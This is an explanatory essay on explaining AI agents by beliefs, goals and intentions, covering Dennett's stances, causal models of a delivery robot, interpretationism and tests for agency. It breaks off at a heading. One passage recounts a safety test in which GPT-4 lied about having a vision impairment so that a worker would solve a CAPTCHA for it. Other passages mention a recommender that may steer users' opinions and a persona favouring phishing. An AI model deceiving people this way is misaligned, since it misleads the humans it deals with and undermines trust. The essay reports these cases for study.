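# Explaining AI agents by their beliefs, goals and intentions: causal models, tests and what the explanations support

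## Explaining what an agent does by what it believes and wants

People usually explain what someone did by what that person believed and wanted. For example, Anna took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology. People now also apply it to AI agents, meaning software that takes actions on its own over many steps. A programmer might say that a coding agent deleted a folder because it thought the folder was a duplicate and was trying to free disk space.

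To make an attribution is to credit a system with a belief, a goal or an intention in order to explain or predict what it does. A belief is, roughly, a state that represents how things are and guides action accordingly. A goal is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, that a system's behaviour tends towards. An intention is an outcome that an agent chose its action to bring about, as opposed to one it merely foresaw. Researchers dispute all of these definitions, and some have tried to replace them with exact ones using structural causal models, a tool from statistics and computer science for calculating what would happen if part of a situation changed.

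### The everyday rule

In *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems*, Larghi and Datteri state the rule behind folk psychology: if someone wants X and believes that the best way to get X is to do Y, then, other things being equal, that person will do Y. Predicting an action this way requires knowing both the desire and the belief. For example, someone who expects rain but enjoys getting soaked will leave the umbrella at home.

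Their example of the rule applied to a machine is a smart speaker. A user named John asks for Rihanna's "Umbrella", and the speaker plays Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna". John can explain this one mistake by supposing that the speaker believed he wanted the Dylan song. He can also explain it without mentioning beliefs or wants, by supposing that some component garbled his words while turning sound into text.

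People readily explain behaviour in psychological terms. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 1944 experiment in which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed participants a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen. When asked to describe the film, the participants attributed intentions, emotions and personalities to the shapes. So the fact that an explanation by beliefs and desires comes naturally is poor evidence that it is true.

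Heider proposed a better way than first impressions to tell purposeful action from mere motion, which is to see whether an agent that meets an obstacle tries another way to the same end. Miller borrows an example from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in which Romeo climbs or knocks down a wall between him and Juliet, while iron filings blocked by a wall from reaching a magnet simply stop. Heider's test concerns what would happen if circumstances changed, which is also what a causal model is for. Miller adds in his survey that people who ask for an explanation nearly always have an alternative in mind and want to know why the agent did this *rather than* that.

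The rule does not cover everything people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, revised 2025) reports Peter Carruthers's argument that beliefs and desires do not explain habits, fast skilled performance or many emotional reactions well. If he is right about people, we should expect some of an AI agent's behaviour to fall outside the rule too.

### Dennett's three stances

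In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer.

To predict a chess computer's move from the physical stance, one starts with the machine's physical state and applies the laws of nature, following the electrical input through the circuits to the resulting move. This would work in principle, but it would be far too laborious. The physical stance is useful when something breaks, since predicting what a flooded computer will do requires no theory of chess.

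Taking the design stance means predicting what a thing will do by assuming that it works as designed, whatever it is made of. In an example from *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), almost anyone can tell from the outside of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. The prediction holds only while the clock works as designed, so predicting what it would do if filled with liquid helium requires physics.

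The intentional stance ignores the system's design too. One treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe given its position and want given its purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. Dennett observed that the best chess programs of 1971 had become too complex for their designers to predict from the design. An opponent did better to work out the best move and expect the computer to make it. This prediction assumes that the program plays well, so it fails wherever the program has a weakness.

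Dennett also gave working rules for attributing beliefs and goals. An observer credits the system with the truths that its experience has made available and that bear on its interests, and attributes a false belief only with an explanation of how it arose. For example, a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another believes that the cat is at the first and the cheese at the second. It wants the cheese and wants to avoid the cat, so it will go for the cheese. The observer infers the mouse's beliefs from its behaviour by assuming its desires, and infers its desires by assuming its beliefs. Dennett accepted this circularity.

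Explanations by belief and desire can be hard to refute, though. Dennett noted that when a prediction about a person fails, people first revise what they took her to know (perhaps she didn't hear) or how much they took her to care, and only much later question her rationality. An explanation that one can always repair in this way rules out very little. Dennett's example is a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This theory predicts the lectern's behaviour perfectly, but Dennett answers that it adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit. For the mouse or the chess computer, the intentional stance yields predictions that would be hard to get otherwise. Dennett went on to hold that such predictive success is all there is to having beliefs, a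 view called interpretationism, which has serious rivals.

### Language model agents and how training shapes them

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. To turn it into an agent, developers add prompts, tools, memory and control logic, which *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) calls a harness. The tools let the model run code or browse the web, for example. In the cycle that *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes, the agent selects an action, which may be a tool call, a step of written reasoning or a final answer. The environment returns an observation, which extends the record of the interaction, and the agent selects its next action. An agent repairing a program might open a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and change another line.

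An agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to its actions. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines it as a function from the whole history of the interaction to a probability for each possible action, and places it in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* instead treats the policy as a product of both the model and the harness around it. The second definition seems safer for attributing beliefs and goals. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* starts from the fact that developers can raise an agent's performance by changing its guidance and control without changing the model, so a claim about what "the agent" wants may be true of a model in one harness and false in another.

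Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text. They later apply reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make actions that led to high reward more probable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the language model as the policy in this loop. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from refinement after the initial training.

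The criterion for reward varies. In *SENTINEL* (2026), an automatic evaluator checks whether the finished interaction satisfies the user's request and the constraints of the environment. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), the reward depends on whether the agent's final answer is correct. Both procedures optimize the policy's average reward over a set of training tasks. Two policies that reach the same correct answers by different routes therefore earn the same reward, and performance on tasks outside the set doesn't affect the average.

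Nobody writes beliefs or goals into the parameters. A prompt may state a goal, but the policy may not pursue it. The design stance is therefore weak here. Developers know how they trained the agent and can read the harness code, but the parameters are not a list of instructions that one could follow to work out the next action. This makes the intentional stance look attractive, so it is worth knowing exactly what taking it commits one to.

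### A robot, a bridge and a causal model

For example, suppose a delivery robot has to cross a river. It can take a bridge, which is sometimes closed, or a longer road, which is always open. The robot cannot see the bridge from the fork, but a signal there shows either "open" or "closed".

A structural causal model of this situation consists of variables and equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that each equation describes how one variable depends on its immediate causes. The robot needs four variables: the state of the bridge, the signal, the route and the payoff. Suppose that the bridge is open on half of all trips, and that the signal is wrong on one trip in ten. Then the equations are:

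- Bridge = open or closed, with equal chance.
- Signal = the state of the bridge, except that on one trip in ten a fault makes it show the opposite.
- Route = bridge if the signal shows "open", road if it shows "closed".
- Payoff = 10 for taking the bridge when it is open, 0 for taking it when it is closed, 6 for taking the road.

All the randomness in the model comes from two background variables, one for whether the bridge is open and one for whether the signal has a fault. Causal modellers call such variables exogenous because nothing inside the model determines them. Given their values, everything else in the model can be calculated.

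A drawing of the model shows the names of the four variables, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Arrows run from Bridge to Signal, from Signal to Route, and from Route to Payoff. Another runs directly from Bridge to Payoff, because the state of the bridge matters if the robot drives onto it. No arrow runs directly from Bridge to Route, because the bridge can affect the robot's choice only through the signal. The drawing shows which variables depend on which but, unlike the equations, doesn't show how.

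The equations distinguish observing something from bringing it about. Suppose the bridge is open on 50 of 100 trips. The signal correctly shows "open" on 45 of those trips, and wrongly shows "open" on 5 of the 50 trips when the bridge is closed. The signal therefore shows "open" on 50 trips, and the bridge is open on 45 of them, so anyone who sees "open" should put the probability that the bridge is open at 0.9. If a technician rewires the signal to show "open" permanently, the bridge is still open on only 50 of the 100 trips, so the probability is 0.5.

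The technician has performed an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside, regardless of what would normally determine its value. In the model, one replaces the equation for that variable with the chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. This removes the arrow into Signal but keeps the arrow out of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, somebody pours kerosene into a gas grill and drops in a match. The flame no longer depends on the gas knob, but how the meat cooks still depends on the flame.

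### What would have happened otherwise

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened on a particular occasion had something been different. Calculating it therefore requires using what is already known about that occasion. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) divides the calculation into three steps. The first, abduction, is to work out what the background variables must have been. The second, action, is to intervene, and the third, prediction, is to compute the result with the background variables held fixed.

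Suppose that on Tuesday the signal showed "open" and the robot took the bridge, but the bridge was closed, so the payoff was 0. We can work out what the payoff would have been had the bridge been open in three steps. First, we infer that the signal had a fault, because it showed "open" when the bridge was closed (abduction). Second, we set the bridge to open (action). Third, we work out what the robot would do (prediction). The fault is still there, so the signal now shows "closed", and the robot takes the road and gets 6 rather than the 10 most people would have guessed.

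They would have been right about a slightly different signal, one that never reverses but sticks at "open" on one trip in ten, sticks at "closed" on another one in ten, and works properly on the other eight. It too is wrong a tenth of the time, whatever the state of the bridge. Neither a record of past trips nor an experiment that sets the bridge or the signal once on each trip could distinguish the two signals. But on Tuesday the sticking signal must have been stuck at "open", so if the bridge had been open, the robot would still have seen "open", taken the bridge and collected 10. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* warns that counterfactual answers depend strongly on exactly how the background variables enter the model, as they do here. This matters for attributions because some definitions of intention rest on counterfactuals.

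### Adding a decision and a utility

In the model so far, an equation determines how the robot responds to the signal, much as one determines how the signal responds to the bridge, and nothing represents a choice. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents choices with a structural causal influence model, or causal influence model for short. This model marks some variables as an agent's decisions and others as its utility, a number expressing how good an outcome is by the agent's own goals. A decision variable has no equation, so the agent supplies a policy in its place. With the policy added, the model is an ordinary structural causal model and supports the same interventions and counterfactuals.

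For the robot, Route becomes the decision and Payoff the utility. The arrows stay where they were, but the one from Signal to Route now marks what the agent can observe when it decides. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility, the probability-weighted average of utility.

If p is the probability the robot assigns to the bridge being open, taking the bridge has an expected utility of 10 × p + 0 × (1 − p), or 10p. The road gives 6 for certain, so the bridge is better when p exceeds 0.6 and equally good when p is exactly 0.6. After an "open" signal, p is 0.9 and the bridge is worth 9. After a "closed" signal, p is 0.1 and the bridge is worth 1. The optimal policy is therefore to follow the signal, which yields 9 on half of the trips and 6 on the other half, an average of 7.5. Without a signal, p would be 0.5 and the robot would do best to take the road every time for 6, so the signal is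 worth 1.5 a trip. Everitt and colleagues call an observation material when removing it lowers the best attainable utility in this way.

If the technician from the earlier example fixes the signal at "open" and the robot doesn't know about the rewiring, it keeps following the signal, takes the bridge every time and averages 5, which is worse than if it had never had a signal. If it learns of the rewiring and chooses its policy afresh, p falls to 0.5 and it takes the road. The intervention on the signal is the same in both cases, but the robot's world model, its own model of how its surroundings work, is different. A prediction of its behaviour has to take that model into account.

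The example is far simpler than any language model agent. Everitt and colleagues analyze only a single decision, while a coding agent may make hundreds in one task. One can sometimes treat the choice of an entire policy as the single decision, however. The analyst also wrote down the robot's payoffs and probabilities in advance, whereas an observer of a real agent has to work them out.

An observer who knows none of the numbers might watch the robot take the bridge and explain that it believed the bridge was open and wanted the higher payoff. This explanation raises three questions. The first is what would make it true. It might be enough that the explanation predicts the robot's behaviour well, or something inside the robot might have to represent the bridge. The second is which observations or interventions would show the explanation to be false. The third is what anyone could conclude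 from it if it passed such tests, for instance about who should answer for a lost delivery, or about how the robot would behave at a fork unlike any it met in training. Such a fork is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which an agent was trained or observed and those in which it is used.

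## What would make such an explanation true

Philosophers disagree about what would make the observer's explanation of the robot's choice true. Interpretationists think it depends only on the robot's behaviour, including what it would do in other circumstances. Representationalists think something inside the robot must also represent the state of the bridge and help produce the choice.

### Interpretationism

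Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define interpretationism roughly as follows: a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. The philosopher Simon Goldstein defends a version of this with Harvey Lederman in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). In a comment on the blog pauldfr, he compares beliefs to tectonic plates. His reasoning is roughly this:

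1. Things of some kind exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of the relevant data. Tectonic plates exist because they are part of the best theory of the geological data.
2. The data of psychology are behaviour.
3. The best theory of some AI systems' behaviour includes beliefs and desires.
4. So those systems have beliefs and desires, whether or not they contain structured inner representations.

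Goldstein and Lederman call their view objective interpretationism, because it makes beliefs as real as the plates.

The second premise is the doubtful one. Geologists study the Earth's surface, but they also study earthquake waves that have passed through the interior. Researchers can look inside a language model too, and anyone who counts what they find there as psychological data could accept the first premise and still require inner representations. An interpretationist might answer that people successfully attributed beliefs to one another for thousands of years without looking inside anyone's skull, though those people were dealing with creatures built much like themselves.

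Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) tries to say when a theory of this sort picks out something real. It proposes that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. One of its examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. One group of five cells, called a glider, re-forms itself one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who tracks gliders can predict the grid well ahead without computing every cell, though the prediction fails if something gets in a glider's way. Dennett thought of beliefs and desires as patterns in behaviour that work in much the same way, since predicting with them saves an enormous amount of calculation but is sometimes wrong.

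By this standard, the delivery robot barely qualifies. One line summarizes a record of 100 trips without mentioning beliefs: "it takes the bridge when the signal shows 'open'". Beliefs and desires become useful only when circumstances vary more. Suppose the payoff for the road rises from 6 to 9.5. When the signal shows "open", the one-line rule still predicts the bridge. But an observer who thinks that the robot is 90% confident in an "open" signal and that it wants the highest payoff will predict the road, because the bridge is worth only 9.

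Goldstein and Lederman's description of a chatbot is also short. They say it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also wants whatever the prompt asks for (reported in Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*).

### A stored table and a thermostat

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by typed message for an hour. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. Each time someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies are as good as an intelligent person's, but Block thought the machine no more intelligent than a toaster. If he is right, we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system thinks.

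One reply to Block's lookup-table machine is that nobody could build it. If a person could type any of ten sensible things at each of 100 turns, the table would need at least 10^100 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block answered that he was asking what intelligence *is*, so the machine only has to be conceivable. An interpretationist can instead accept that the machine has beliefs, or can add a rule that behaviour read off from a table doesn't count, though that would mean conceding that inner workings matter.

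I think the concession is right, for a reason that doesn't depend on intuitions about toasters.

Learning that the bridge is closed changes many of a person's later remarks and actions. A programmer would have to rewrite each affected entry in the table separately, because no single state of the machine represents the bridge. No one has built such a table for whole conversations, but a language model may have memorised particular answers, so we still have to ask in each case whether it did.

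DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* raises the opposite objection, that interpretationism attributes too many mental states to artificial systems. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is cold, so one could say that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. Unlike the lectern said to want to stay put, the thermostat responds to changes in temperature.

In *True Believers*, Dennett points out that a simple thermostat would behave the same way if someone connected it to a water tank instead of a boiler, so little about it ties its states to room temperature. As a thermostat gains more sensors and more ways of acting, fewer interpretations fit. Dennett saw no sharp point at which real belief begins. On this view, the simple thermostat is a very poor case of belief, which seems acceptable because anyone who knows how the switch works gains nothing by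 mentioning the thermostat's beliefs.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps Dennett's method but treats its success only as evidence. If explaining a system by beliefs and goals works well, that is evidence that the system is an agent, but it isn't what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. On this reading the evidence can mislead, as it would with Block's machine.

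### Representationalism

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe the representationalist view that a system with a belief or desire must have an inner state that carries information, has content that can be assessed (for a belief, as true or false), can cause things to happen, and plays the right role in the system. A belief that the bridge is open and a desire that it be open have the same content but different roles. The belief guides a robot's choice of route, while the desire might lead it to call a repair crew.

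Successful prediction doesn't meet these requirements because different internal structures can produce the same behaviour. Finding a representation doesn't meet them either. *Are language models rational?* (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that language models represent the world, but points out that not every representation is a belief. People also represent things they only imagine or hope for.

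Friedman and Duede also discuss acceptance, which means treating something as true for a practical purpose. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence throughout a trial without believing in it. Researchers often look for beliefs with a probe, a small program trained to detect some piece of information in a model's internal activity. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe could tell belief from acceptance, because both can guide what a system does. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay fairly stable across contexts, whereas acceptance shifts with what is at stake. Representationalists therefore need behavioural evidence too, which Friedman and Duede recommend gathering by varying the situation and watching what the system does.

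*AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some language model agents store their information and plans as English sentences, which plainly have content. This makes it easier to find states with content, but it doesn't show that those states guide action. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions from several theories of representation, but find the evidence for stable dispositions to act inconclusive.

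### Having a reason and acting on it

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the reason that explains an action must be one of its causes. Suppose Anna took an umbrella. She expected rain and wanted to stay dry, but she had also borrowed the umbrella from a friend she was about to meet, and wanted to return it. She may have taken it only to return it. Then her wish to stay dry was *a* reason to take the umbrella, but not the reason she took it. Since both reasons fit the action equally well, Davidson concluded that the "because" in "she took it because she wanted to return it" must mark a causal connection.

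Some philosophers of the time objected that causes must be logically separate from their effects, whereas the description of a desire to take an umbrella already mentions taking one. Davidson replied that this connection depends on how we describe the events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true, but something still caused the fire. A harder problem, which he raised a decade later, is that a desire can cause an action in the wrong way. A climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the man's fall, but he didn't let go *for* that reason.

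Davidson's argument means that showing that an action is reasonable given some belief and desire isn't enough to explain it. The argument doesn't refute interpretationism, and Lederman and Mahowald count Davidson among the interpretationists.

List, drawing partly on the philosopher James Woodward, gives a test for which reason caused an action. A mental state explains an action if changing the state would change the action. List divides this into two counterfactual conditions. The agent would not have performed the action without the state, and with the state, the agent would also perform it in other, similar circumstances. For example, a committee member's intention to vote "yes" explains why her arm went up if it would have stayed down without the intention and, with the intention, would go up again in a similar vote.

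The delivery robot could be built in two ways. Both versions store an estimate of the probability that the bridge is open, which is 0.9 after an "open" signal and 0.1 after a "closed" one. The calculating robot multiplies the estimate by 10, compares the result with 6 and picks the better route. In the wired robot, the signal controls the steering directly, and the estimate only appears on a screen for maintenance staff. Both robots follow the signal and average 7.5 a trip. An observer who reads the estimates can predict every route either robot takes.

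Suppose an engineer leaves the signal at "open" but changes both robots' estimates to 0.1. The calculating robot takes the road, because it now calculates that the bridge is worth only 1. The wired robot still takes the bridge. So the explanation "it took the bridge because it estimated that the bridge was probably open" is true of the calculating robot and false of the wired one, even though it predicted both robots' choices equally well.

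The test also shows which description of the cause is right. Lowering the calculating robot's estimate from 0.9 to 0.8 doesn't change its choice, because the bridge is then worth 8, which is still enough. The estimate affects the choice only through whether it exceeds 0.6. List argues similarly that in brains and computers, a precise physical state is often too detailed to be what makes the difference, while a broader state, such as a belief or goal, may be at the right level.

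An interpretationist could reply that the number on the screen was never the wired robot's belief, and that observing the robot in a wider range of situations would have shown this. If both robots learn that a technician has fixed the signal at "open", both estimates fall to 0.5, but only the calculating robot switches to the road. So an observer can sometimes tell the two apart without looking inside them, but only if the observer knows which situations to try.

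The same question arises for what language models write about their own reasons. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts a safety test in which GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to write out its reasoning, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The written reasoning fits the lie, but to learn whether it explains the lie, one would have to change that text, keep the rest of the conversation the same and see whether the reply changed.

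### Which entity holds the belief

Suppose the company installs the calculating robot's program in two robots, which approach the same bridge from opposite ends. One sees a signal showing "open" and estimates a 0.9 probability that the bridge is open. The other sees a signal showing "closed" and estimates 0.1. Because each running robot has its own estimate, it makes little sense to ask what the program believes about the bridge. The payoffs of 10, 6 and 0, however, are part of the program and the same in both robots. When a belief and a goal together explain an action, the belief may therefore belong to the running robot and the goal to the program.

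Language models raise this problem on a large scale, because one trained model takes part in many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin review the candidates for the agent being explained, drawing on a classification by the philosopher David Chalmers. The trained model is a poor candidate because it stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a conversation may move from a server in New York to one in Texas, and a single chip can handle several conversations at once. This leaves what they call a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.

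In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers prefers to identify what people talk to with the conversation thread, which continues even if the provider switches models halfway through. He describes it as a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as expressing that belief, whether or not the belief is real. Goldstein also assigns beliefs and desires at roughly the level of the conversation.

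Beckmann and Butlin think that switching to a different model also means switching to a different mind. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results that it uses in later steps. In one experiment they cite, Anthropic's model Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", and a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line. If a new model took over in the middle of that line, it would receive the words so far but not the stored results. It would have to compute its own, and might end the line with "habit" instead. If beliefs and intentions are inner states, the first model's would be lost in the switch.

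The beliefs may instead belong to a character that the chatbot plays. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan and colleagues, 2023) suggests this view and illustrates it with twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. Suppose a chatbot says it has thought of an object, and the user asks it to reveal the answer several times from the same point in the game. It may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. In that case the chatbot never had a particular object in mind, although its character said it did.

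We can predict a character's behaviour without assuming the character has a mind of its own. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes a role-playing game between Callum and Roberta, in which Roberta plays a queen. Callum can predict the queen's moves by asking what the queen wants. He can predict them equally well by asking what Roberta wants the queen to do, and this second method works better when somebody steps out of character to settle a dispute about the game.

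The comparison is weaker for language models if there is no stable player behind the character. Beckmann and Butlin cite work on personas, which are stable profiles of traits and values that a model can adopt. One study they describe found an internal signal that tracks how much a model favours a task. In the usual assistant persona, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but in an "evil" persona it was strong for phishing. The preference therefore seems to belong to the persona, not to the model as a whole.

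Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, an openly available model. They took a conversation in which the model had drifted into claiming to be conscious, and edited the stored results from its earlier replies to move them towards the assistant persona, without changing the visible text. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. This is the kind of intervention that Woodward's test requires, though on only one model and one conversation. They conclude that a mind might be a virtual instance, the part of an instance in which one persona is active, or the machinery behind a persona wherever it appears.

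To explain a single action, it usually makes sense to start with the conversation or run in which it happened. If a coding agent deleted a folder because it believed the folder was a duplicate, it formed that belief during the run, and other runs of the same model had no information about the folder. A claim about the model's general goals requires evidence from many runs.

### Defenders and sceptics

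Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the boldest position, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from what they regard as a plain observation, that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions correctly on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things believes them. They also argue that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that anything with intentions has the goal of carrying them out. They conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs, intentions and goals. They say this argument doesn't depend on functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by their causal roles, or on any details of how the model works.

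Cappelen and Dever's argument depends mostly on its opening observation. *Are language models rational?* objects that a model can answer correctly from information stored inside it without that information amounting to knowledge. Cappelen and Dever would reply that we don't inspect people's brains before saying that they answered a question. But we already know a great deal about what usually produces people's answers. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) objects instead that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions would be. Even if Cappelen and Dever's conclusion is right, we can't learn from it *which* belief or goal produced a particular action.

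They are more convincing against the claim that a language model is "just" a text predictor. They point out that a van Gogh painting is both pigment in oil and a work of art. List adds that describing a computer's circuits doesn't make a description of its software false. A sceptic therefore has to show that explanations by beliefs and goals add nothing, not just that the system runs on arithmetic.

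*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words have meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot have those intentions. Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) is more cautious. Saying that a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed is harmless, because nobody asks the watch to do better next time. But language models often behave like people despite being built very differently, so Shanahan wants us to understand how they work before we describe them in the terms we use for people. He doesn't rule out that such a system could one day deserve the description.

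None of these attributions by itself implies that a system is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. Interpretationists ask whether beliefs and desires explain its behaviour, and Lederman and Mahowald note that this doesn't require consciousness. Representationalists ask about the content and causal role of inner states. The calculating robot's estimate has both in a rudimentary form, but gives no reason to think that the robot feels anything. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats everyday practice as a reasonable but fallible basis for attributing beliefs and desires to language models, and urges more caution about consciousness. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their argument. Someone who holds that only conscious beings have real beliefs would need separate evidence of consciousness before attributing any.

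### Purposes from outside

In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes. But he holds that these purposes come from outside the agents, whereas living things have purposes of their own. He says this is true of current AI systems even when they pursue goals that nobody wanted them to have. He thinks future systems could develop their own purposes, and that people can choose whether to build such systems.

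Tom Cochrane goes further in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). He argues that a real agent's goals must be independent of anyone else's, and that a thermostat regulates the temperature without having the goal of doing so. AI agents can come up with complex and unexpected sub-goals, but he considers these meaningless without the aims people set, just as running past a defender is meaningless outside a game of football. He says living things can generate their own goals because their mental activity grows out of keeping themselves alive.

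List's definition of an agent has no such requirement. He defines a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved, or a ranking of such states, wherever it came from. This seems to be the better definition for explaining behaviour. A footballer's sub-goal of getting past the defender explains why she swerved left, even if her coach chose the tactics. The company gave the calculating robot its payoffs, but they still explain why it uses the bridge, because it stops doing so if an engineer changes the stored payoff for the road from 6 to 9.5.

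## How to tell whether a system has goals

When the payoff for the road rises from 6 to 9.5 and the calculating robot learns of it, the robot gives up the bridge. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of response to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it found out that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

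### Intervening on mechanisms

An ordinary causal model shows how the robot's route depends on the signal, but not that this dependence could itself change. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable, which fixes how that variable depends on its causes. The robot's model gets four:

- The mechanism for Bridge is how often the bridge is open, which is half of all trips.
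- The mechanism for Signal is how often the signal is wrong, which is one trip in ten.
- The mechanism for Route is the robot's policy.
- The mechanism for Payoff is the list of payoffs: 10, 0 and 6.

An experimenter intervenes on a mechanism by changing it permanently, letting the robot learn of the change (from the results of many trips, say) and then observing the policy the robot settles on. The technician who secretly fixed the signal at "open" gave the robot no chance to adapt, so that experiment couldn't show whether the robot was an agent.

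Suppose the calculating robot updates its stored numbers from experience. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed and records what responds. If the road pays 9.5, the robot takes it every time. If the signal is wrong half the time, it carries no information, and the robot again takes the road every time. The robot also always takes the road if the bridge is open on only 10 of 100 trips. The signal then shows "open" correctly on 9 trips and wrongly on 9 of the other 90, so after an "open" signal the bridge is worth only 5. The robot's policy therefore responds to all three other mechanisms.

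The experimenter next cuts links in the model to separate what the robot values as an end from what matters to it only as a means. If the state of the bridge no longer affects the signal or the payoff, the robot stops responding to how often the bridge is open. If the route no longer depends on the signal, the robot also stops responding to the signal's error rate. The payoff affects nothing else in the model, so it has no such links to cut, and the robot still responds to it. It stops responding only if its route no longer affects the payoff, for example because the company pays the same sum for either route.

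Kenton and colleagues call a link between mechanisms terminal if cutting the effects of the variable at its start leaves the link in place, but cutting the effects of the variable at its end removes it. The variable at the start of a terminal link is a utility and the one at the end is a decision. The only terminal link here runs from the mechanism for Payoff to the mechanism for Route, so Payoff is the utility and Route is the decision. The experiments have thus recovered the labels that the analyst assigned by hand when setting up the example.

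The wired robot, whose steering the signal controls directly, keeps the same policy through all these changes, so by this definition it isn't an agent.

The method can correct mistakes in safety analyses. *Agent Incentives* considered a content recommender that might push users towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. The paper proposed rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for actual clicks, and concluded that the system would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such a model to data on past users' behaviour. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the fitted model would differ, and so would the system's policy. By their test, such a system may therefore be influencing users in a goal-directed way.

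Kenton and colleagues prove that their method gives the right answer under certain assumptions. One is that the agent finds the best policy after every change, which real systems often won't do. The method also fails when two agents share a utility, as a person and a robot helper might, because it then assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

### Thermostats and the training process

If someone changed a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room was cold. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, so it isn't an agent by itself. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, and Kenton and colleagues count that larger system as an agent.

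They say the same about reinforcement learning. Once training ends, the policy is usually fixed and won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. So the training process counts as part of the agent, and the trained policy alone generally doesn't qualify. Language model agents are harder to classify. Their parameters are also fixed during use, but an agent may stop using a command if its prompt says that the command now deletes files instead of copying them. To the extent that the agent adapts to many such changes, it meets the definition even without counting its training process as part of it.

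The answer also depends on which variables the analyst includes. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If the analyst leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision. This means only that somebody chose to make that thermometer to get correct readings. An analyst who wants to know whether a particular system has goals should therefore check whether the experiment has detected adaptation by that system or by somebody else, such as its designer.

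### How well a goal predicts behaviour

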